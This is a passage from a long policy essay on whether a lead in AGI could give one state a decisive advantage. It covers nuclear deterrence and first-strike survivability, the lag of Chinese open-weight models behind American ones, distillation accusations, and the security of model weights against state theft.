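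His best objection is that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. The Cold War was relatively stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM would require both sides to be ready to strike first, on evidence that only their intelligence services could see. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is easier to interpret, because both sides would know the attack had happened.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one state impose its will. IAPS similarly thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, although a breakthrough could catch it by surprise. Gradual progress would make sabotage less necessary but its timing harder to decide, while a sudden breakthrough would make sabotage more tempting but leave little time for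 it.

### Limiting what a lead can do

A state can also prepare to withstand a rival's lead without trying to stop it. Frelinger and Mueller proposed such a strategy, "AGI Rideout", in April 2026, drawing on developments that had stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons even as those weapons change quickly. The strategy is meant to deter conflict and leave American leaders with as many options as possible, not to slow progress towards AGI.

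Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities. It would train people to keep essential services running when systems fail, and preserve many different means of retaliation so that an attacker could not expect a surprise attack to go unpunished. Mazarr accepts that the promises would be worth little by themselves, because the two governments do not trust each other.

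Resilience depends much less on foresight than ordinary countermeasures do. A power company that can run its grid by hand does not need to know which software flaw an AI will exploit, and it can prepare years in advance. But resilience mainly limits the damage from a sudden attack, and it would help much less against a leader that outproduced everyone else for years.

Resilience might also help a country get ahead. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a study of AI accidents, Jackson (2026) uses scenarios to argue that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into decisive ones. The scenarios are not measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, because a country that recovers from an AI failure in days can risk using AI where a country that needs months cannot.

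## Nuclear retaliation as the hardest test

A nuclear power can fall behind in AI, industry and most kinds of weapon and still be too dangerous to conquer. To remain too dangerous, it needs a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an enemy's first attack. No lead in AGI can give a decisive strategic advantage while even one rival keeps this ability.

### Why retaliation protects a weaker state

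In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon starts from a point made by the strategist Thomas Schelling. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's armed forces to be able to destroy the enemy's cities, but with nuclear missiles it can destroy the cities first. A state that is losing badly on the battlefield can therefore still do terrible harm to the winner.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. It has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. The United States also has thousands more nuclear warheads. Yet the United States cannot safely invade, and it has not managed to make North Korea give up its weapons. The example does not fully isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because nobody invaded North Korea in the half-century before its first nuclear test either, when it had a Chinese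 ally and enough artillery to devastate Seoul.

Fearon says nuclear weapons turned conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If a government would lose V by conceding and D in a nuclear war, holding out makes sense only while the risk of war is below V/D. For North Korea's rulers, losing power might be almost as bad as nuclear war, say a loss of 90 compared with 100, so they would accept a risk of up to 90%. For the United States, leaving them in power might be a loss of only 1 compared with 100, so it would accept a risk of only 1% and would give way first.

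Better tanks and drones do not change this result. AGI would change it by reducing D, the damage that retaliation could do to the leader. The leader could destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them in flight. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either method reliable.

### A disarming first strike

#### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, after writing about AI and deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, which also distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles and destroy every submarine at almost the same moment, because a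 single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make satellites cheap enough to search whole oceans this way. He would add laser satellites that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them. The 200-metre figure looks optimistic, because the airborne lasers that map the seabed usually reach only a few tens of metres. Current drones also have limited endurance, and a rival could attack any that operate near its coast.

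Submarines have been vulnerable before. International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, reports that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union still had missiles on land, and it eventually built quieter submarines and kept more of them near home.

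Defenders have simple countermeasures, such as playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could follow. This might not work for China, because Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep.

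#### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. In most unclassified models, an attacker that spots one of these launchers bombards the whole area the launcher could have reached since. If the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the warheads arrive half an hour after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead covers 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs about 25 of them for one truck. If the warheads arrive ten minutes after the sighting, the attacker needs three.

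Faster analysis of satellite images could therefore make a great difference, and AI is good at this work. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures to train it on. But the defender can raise the number of warheads an attacker needs. Destroying a launcher that drives twice as fast takes 100 warheads instead of 25, and nine convincing decoys for each launcher multiply the number by ten. Roads and terrain reduce all these figures, because a truck cannot go everywhere within the circle. Lalwani adds that crews can put netting over roads, hide in tunnels and move under cloud. In a crisis, their government could also shoot at the satellites.

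#### Command systems

An attacker might instead stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Winter-Levy is most uncertain about this possibility, because AI might find flaws in the networks that carry warnings and orders. But these networks have a lot of redundancy. The American one includes more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. An attacker also could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a country that found the malware might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

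Cutting communications may also fail to prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea declared in 2022 that its forces would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, as the Modern War Institute essay recounts. Such arrangements make a disarming strike less attractive but an accidental launch more likely.

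Fearon points out that a disabled command system could be repaired, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A successful cyberattack would mainly give the attacker time to do either.

### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, four survive. The chance that none survives is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%. For a 90% chance of destroying all 200, the attacker's chance of missing each weapon would have to be no more than about 1 in 1,900.

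Larger arsenals are much harder to destroy completely. With the same 98% chance of destroying each weapon, an attacker would have a 67% chance of destroying all of a 20-weapon arsenal, but only a 0.03% chance of destroying all of a 400-weapon arsenal. AGI could therefore put a small nuclear power at risk long before it threatened Russia or China.

These figures apply if the attacker's successes and failures are independent. The table shows what happens if they are linked. In every row, about four of the 200 weapons survive on average.

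| How successes and failures are linked | Chance that no weapon survives |
|---|---|
| Each weapon's fate is independent | 1.8% |
| Ten submarines carry 20 weapons each, and the attacker has a 98% chance of sinking each submarine | 82% |
| There is a 90% chance that the attacker's methods destroy each weapon with probability 99.9%, and otherwise they manage only 81% | 74% |
| The attack destroys everything 98% of the time and nothing the rest of the time | 98% |
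| Exactly four weapons always escape | 0% |

A weakness that all the weapons share, such as a flaw in the command system, makes complete success much more likely but also makes failure much worse. In the third row, there is a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has misjudged its methods, in which case about 38 weapons survive. The last row could describe an attacker that has only enough drones to follow 196 weapons, or one whose first hits warn the remaining crews in time to escape.

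Missile silos cannot move, so they depend mostly on thick concrete for protection, and more accurate missiles have made that protection less effective. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, estimates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. He adds that attackers used to be limited to two warheads per silo because one explosion could ruin the next warhead, but greater accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, the 96% figure implies an 80% chance for one warhead and 99.2% for three. The chance of destroying all 200 silos rises from 0.03% with two warheads per silo to 20% with three and 73% with four. However, four per silo would take 800 warheads, and the rival might launch its missiles before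 those warheads arrived.

### A near-perfect defence

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to stop warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. The warheads often travel among decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States has been discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

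Defence becomes more useful after a first strike. Suppose again that the attacker destroys each of 200 weapons with probability 0.98, and that its defences stop each survivor with probability 0.9. Each weapon has a 0.2% chance of getting through, and the chance that none does is about 67%. The strike alone would have had a 1.8% chance of complete success, and the defence alone would have had practically none. If decoys reduced the interception rate to 50%, the combined chance of complete success would fall to 13%. Press thinks defences are improving. Some new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as earlier ones, which lets a few ships protect an area the size of the United States.

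AI might also make defence cheaper. Pimpale supposes that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missile price stayed the same, the advantage would reverse. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much aerospace work is intellectual.

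His own evidence supports a smaller reduction. At the two launch companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Eliminating both would cut total costs only two- or threefold, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects such savings, noting that a device for orienting satellites can sell for over $100,000 though its parts may cost a few thousand. But he assumes that the rival gets none of these savings, which is unlikely if its AI is only a few months behind. The rival could also add decoys. Ten decoys at $10,000 each would bring the cost of an attacking missile to $1.1 million, and if the defence could not tell them from the warhead, it would need $1.1 million worth of interceptors.

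Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead across an ocean to a port. Fearon suggests that a state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's country, the way traffickers smuggle drugs, and hide them there in advance. In 2025, Ukraine did something similar with drones, smuggling them deep into Russia and using them to attack airfields. Hidden bombs would be very dangerous in peacetime, because the leader might find one or the people guarding it might lose control of it.

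### Whether the protection is weakening

Lieber and Press have argued since at least 2006 that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. Mother Jones (2006) described their model of an American first strike, which destroyed Russia's entire nuclear arsenal even when the American weapons were less accurate and reliable than expected. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes a more general argument about technology. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and keeping many of them. Greater accuracy has made hardening less effective, better sensors have made hiding less effective, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy. Lieber and Press still thought that a state could deploy its weapons safely, though this would be harder for a small or poor state.

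In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner goes much further. He expects superintelligence to locate even the quietest submarines and build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could also enter a rival's country undetected to find and sabotage its weapons. He claims that a lead of a couple of years would let a state destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties of its own. According to Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest that a race for superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Lonergan regards such claims as hype. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory of mutual sabotage partly depends on this danger, since a state that trusted its nuclear deterrent would have less reason to attack a rival's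 data centres.

Geist gives the most detailed reply in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He argues that locating every weapon using many kinds of sensor reports can be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that decoys make it harder still. Fearon largely agrees. Winter-Levy is less sure the problem is intractable but thinks it is very hard.

Press answers that machine learning is good at picking out subtle patterns in noise, and that it will improve as it gets more data on submarines and launchers. He is probably right that hiding will become harder on average. But the defender needs to hide only a few weapons, while the attacker has to see through every decoy and can't check its conclusions before striking. Press also says that even sceptics accept that commanders will feel less sure of their own forces. Frightened governments may respond by building more weapons or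 preparing to launch them on warning.

#### How much certainty an attacker needs

Much of the disagreement is about politics. Many academic theorists think it makes little difference whether an attacker destroys half the arsenal or 90% of it, unless it can destroy practically everything. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which assumes that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two. In the example with 200 weapons, the attacker has only a 2% chance of escaping retaliation, but the chance that ten or fewer weapons survive is over 99%. A government that felt safe would never accept ten nuclear explosions on its territory, but one that thought a nuclear war was about to begin anyway might prefer ten to 200.

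More accurate weapons could also make a first strike easier to contemplate. The blast radius grows with the cube root of a weapon's explosive power, so halving the miss distance lets a weapon with an eighth of the power destroy the same target. Pimpale estimates that precise, low-powered weapons could reduce deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate would not apply if the attacker had to bombard large areas to hit mobile launchers.

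#### The time a defender needs

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes before they adapt, a first strike might work for a time. The defender's simplest measures need no advanced AI. An army can cover roads with netting and build decoys in weeks or months, but new submarines take many years.

The defender also has to notice the danger. Large numbers of satellites and interceptors are easy to see, and a rival would have years to respond while the leader built them. It would get no such warning if an AI suddenly became much better at interpreting images the leader already had. This is the most plausible way for a short lead to matter, and Lalwani accepts that a very rapid rise in AI capability could change the conclusion. But she doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's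 nuclear weapons. A president's doubts might delay an attack until the opportunity had passed. A cautious rival could also disperse its weapons and add decoys before it had any evidence of a breakthrough.

### What retaliation does not prevent

A threat of nuclear war is credible only when the stakes are high. If nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for each side as losing an uninhabited reef, neither should accept more than a 1% risk of war over it. The side with better conventional forces can then seize the reef and leave its rival to decide whether to escalate. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state take such territory, even from a nuclear power.

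Nuclear powers have come under attack repeatedly. India struck infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia, and Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities. None of the attackers was trying to conquer the country it struck, so these cases fit Fearon's account, but they show how much force a state can use against a nuclear power without provoking nuclear retaliation.

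A leader could exploit this by advancing in small steps. If the rival loses 2 on the same scale with each step, it loses 40 after twenty steps, which it would never have conceded all at once. To stop this, the rival has to choose a step and convince the leader that it will risk nuclear war over that step after tolerating the earlier ones.

Allies are harder to protect than one's own territory, because defending them means risking one's own cities for somebody else's. If an AI leader gained a large conventional military advantage near a rival's allies, those allies might stop believing the rival's promises to defend them and make their own arrangements with the leader, which would isolate the rival without an attack.

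Subversion gives a government even less to retaliate against, since it may not know who is responsible. Fearon doubts that AGI could persuade a whole population to believe whatever its owner wanted. He thinks AGI is more likely to spread distrust, which would make it harder for a country to act together. Nuclear weapons also cannot stop a rival's economy from growing faster. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, after years of economic decline and growing internal division. Russia kept most of the arsenal and has remained too dangerous to invade.

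## Imitation and espionage

Nuclear weapons can protect a state that has fallen behind, but they do not help it catch up. To catch up, it has to develop the leader's technology itself, copy it or steal it. In AI, several companies with far less compute than the leaders have stayed no more than months behind them.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the comparison gives a rough estimate of the American lead over China. The estimate is rough because Chinese companies also have closed models and seem increasingly to keep their best ones private, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

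In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed models on average since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. To allow for error in the scores, they counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-scorings. When they required it to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

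For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On the scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the two could count as level under the lenient test. The average gap over the whole period was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. A four-month lag is therefore probably near the low end of the plausible range.

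The British estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber ability comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before. AISI also ran both on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model in cyber even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that test, although AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

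Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates, which the table adds to the others.

| Published | Measured by | Ability | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
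| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The later figures are longer, but they cover narrower abilities and use different methods, so they do not establish that the gap is widening.

#### Why benchmarks may misstate the gap

Developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it equally good at other work. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks, and finds that the public ones understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months would be closer to eight. But private tests may overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use open-weight models hosted by outside companies, which may run the models badly.

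The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test, as Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, shows. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested K3 together, it was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks. The benchmarks would therefore have been a poor guide for a state that wants to attack computer networks.

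All these figures also measure how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. A leader that wants to use its advantage needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The blogger scaling01 separates these two gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and notes that the second is a forecast. A follower that is four months behind might need a year to reach the leader's present level if it has run short of chips, or two months if it has just found a more efficient training method.

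### Research, staff and independent discovery

A follower can learn a lot without breaking any rules. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI's o1 was the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Within months, several other developers had their own, and some used several times less compute to train them.

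Published research gives a follower methods and saves it from many dead ends. The leader can read the same papers, so they close the gap only to the extent that the leader already knew what was in them. Hired staff bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. But staff also move from followers to leaders, and the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

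Of these routes, only independent discovery can put a follower ahead. A shortage of compute may even encourage it, because a company with little to spare has more reason to try an unproven method that might save a lot. DeepSeek has invented several techniques that other developers admire. But testing new ideas takes compute. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), two Chinese companies, use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying has not removed their need to experiment.

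None of these routes provides compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release might need another three months to train its own, while the leader continued developing its models.

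### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends a stronger "teacher" model many questions or tasks, keeps the useful answers and trains its own "student" model on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The student gains abilities that the teacher's developer may have spent a great deal of money developing.

Even a small number of answers from one model can help train another. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

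A distilled model is usually less capable than the model it was trained to imitate, and the gap is larger for smaller models. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into several smaller ones, and Epoch AI gives their scores on AIME (a school mathematics competition), MATH (mathematics problems of varying difficulty) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
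|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student seems to perform well for its compute on MATH, but on AIME it gets little more than a third of the teacher's score. A developer that wanted only one narrow skill could therefore save far more compute than one that wanted everything the teacher can do. Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving for broad ability and doubts that it reaches tenfold. To reason well in unfamiliar situations, a student usually also needs to learn by trial and error, which takes more compute.

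A rough calculation shows what this might do to a lag. Effective compute (hardware and software combined) has grown about tenfold a year. If a follower has G times less compute and distillation makes each unit of it go E times as far, then

lag in months = 12 · log₁₀(G/E)

A follower with a tenfold compute disadvantage and no help from distillation is 12 months behind. If distillation makes its compute go three times as far, the lag falls to about six months, and if it makes it go five times as far, to a little under four. These results are close to the measured lags, but this only weakly supports the formula because several other factors could explain those lags. The formula assumes that both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate and that their methods are otherwise equally good.

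Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on the teacher model. It cannot take a model past what the teacher can demonstrate, and it cannot start until the follower has access to the teacher. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

#### The accusations of 2026

American developers made their complaints public in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic also accused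 Alibaba in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the think tank SCSP, combines the two sets of figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities it reportedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using tools |
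| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified these counts. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude, according to an estimate that Epoch AI cites. That is roughly 7,700 tokens per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, it obtained a little over one billion tokens. Distilling R1 takes about four billion. So MiniMax probably got enough to improve a model substantially, but what DeepSeek took from Claude can explain only a small part of its progress.

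Copying can also begin almost at once. Anthropic says that when it released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accused the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reported that Z.ai alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

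Parts of the advisory are careless. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of those models is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025. DeepSeek had also first released both V3 and R1 by January 2025. It published later versions of both, so the accusation may be right in substance, but the dates cannot all be correct.

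China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In at least one reported case, an American company, Thinking Machines, used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as early training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The cases differ somewhat, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for anyone to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

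After American officials accused Moonshot of building K3 on Anthropic's Fable model, several independent researchers pointed out that there was no public evidence for this, and some credited K3's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). The September advisory repeated the accusation.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The timing suggests that it was only one factor. On SCSP's approximate figures, the gap on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, only weeks after the period in which the agencies say the campaigns began.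 By November 2025 it had grown again to about 9 points. Unless large-scale distillation started earlier than the agencies say, other factors must explain much of the narrowing, though distillation may since have helped Chinese companies to keep up.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A state that steals a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities at once and can remove its safeguards. It avoids the whole cost of training but still needs compute to run the model. That need is a minor obstacle to a cyberattack, which takes little compute, but a major one to a research programme that depends on millions of AI workers.

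A stolen model also becomes outdated. Suppose a rival's own models are four months behind the leader's and it steals the leader's newest one. In four months, the rival's own programme will have produced something as good. Stealing the newest model every six months would cut its average lag from four months to about 2.7. The gain would be larger if the stolen model sped up the rival's own research, and much larger if the rival had been years behind.

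A rival that steals the leader's training methods, rather than its model weights, still has to train a model, just as Soviet engineers with American drawings still had to make plutonium. But it can use the methods again for its next model and combine them with its own. Even perfect security for the weights would not protect this knowledge, much of which researchers carry in their heads.

#### What defence against a state would require

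RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how to protect AI models' weights from theft. It identifies 38 kinds of attack and sets out five security levels, each meant to defeat a stronger attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
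| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Some of the recommendations are ordinary good practice, such as keeping few copies of the weights, giving few people access to them, watching for disloyal staff and paying outside experts to look for weaknesses. SL5 goes far beyond this and would need fully isolated networks, hard physical limits on how much data can leave them, and specialised hardware that did not yet exist. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues judged that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and would probably take at least five years, with help from government security agencies.

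Progress since then has mostly been at the lower levels. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection with Claude Opus 4, including limiting the flow of data out of its systems and requiring two people to approve access to the weights. It aimed these measures at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated states. Miles Brundage therefore still seems right that AI companies are not ready for skilled state hackers. No state is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because some of the atomic spies stayed hidden for a long time.

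SL5 would also slow the leader, because researchers work faster when they can reach the model easily and share results freely. A company that isolated its networks would give up some speed so that rivals took longer to copy its model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a theft is and how far ahead the company already is.

### Whether a stolen model is like a stolen aircraft

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli have argued that modern weapons are hard to copy even for a state that has stolen the designs. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they reason as follows:

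1. Weapons have become far more complex. A military aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and has about 300,000 now.
2. In so complex a system, a small flaw or mismatch can ruin performance, and engineers find such problems only by building and testing.
3. Much of what they learn is tacit, meaning that it lies in the experience of people and organisations and not in any document.
4. A thief who takes the documents therefore still lacks most of what it needs, and has to build up its own industry and experience.

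Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany was building comparable ships within a few years, partly because its existing industries had most of the skills required. China spent much longer trying to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with extensive cyber espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, at first with Russian engines, and Gilli and Gilli thought it was still inferior. China has since built J-20s in large numbers and developed its own engines for them. The F-22's complexity therefore delayed China by over a decade but did not stop it from fielding a stealth fighter.

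Someone who steals a model's weights needs little of the tacit knowledge that went into training, because the weights already incorporate it. The copy performs exactly like the original on suitable chips, whether or not the thief understands why. By contrast, even a complete aircraft is hard to copy. Soviet engineers had whole American B-29 bombers to take apart from 1944, and their version did not fly until 1947.

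Complexity makes everything around the model much harder to copy than the model itself. Advanced chips are among the most complex things anyone makes, which helps explain China's trouble with them. A thief who stole the model's weights would also need the software that runs it efficiently, and might have to adapt that software to different hardware. Above all, the thief would need experience that the weights do not reveal in order to train the next model. If the leader then stopped further thefts, the thief would have one excellent model and no quick way to improve on it.

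This barrier might be lower for AGI. Nobody can learn to make jet engines just by stealing a fighter, but a stolen AGI could do AI research, explain chip manufacture and help engineers learn from their mistakes, which Gilli and Gilli say they must do. This would take time and experiments, and the AGI could not create a chip factory from nothing. But a lead in AGI could be easier to lose than a lead in stealth aircraft, unless the leader kept the weights secure or had far more compute.

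### What would lengthen the lag

A leader can slow imitation by publishing less. Companies already keep most details of their best models secret, but everyone can still see what is possible from the products on sale. Secrecy inside a company does more harm to its own research, since researchers who cannot see one another's results repeat one another's mistakes.

Keeping the best models for internal use does more to prevent distillation, because rivals cannot query them. Epoch AI lists this among the main limits on distillation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding also hides part of the lead. Suppose that outsiders measure a four-month lag between released models, and that the leader uses each model privately for three months before releasing it. If the follower releases its own models immediately, the true lag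 is seven months. If the follower waits two months, the true lag is five. A hidden lead could give a state the advantage of surprise, but rivals that suspect one may overestimate it, which is dangerous if they are considering a preventive attack.

A developer that withholds a model gives up the revenue that pays for the next one. A cheaper option is to detect distillation and give suspected copiers altered or weaker answers, as the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend. But honest customers who use a model heavily can look like copiers, and they would get worse answers without knowing it.

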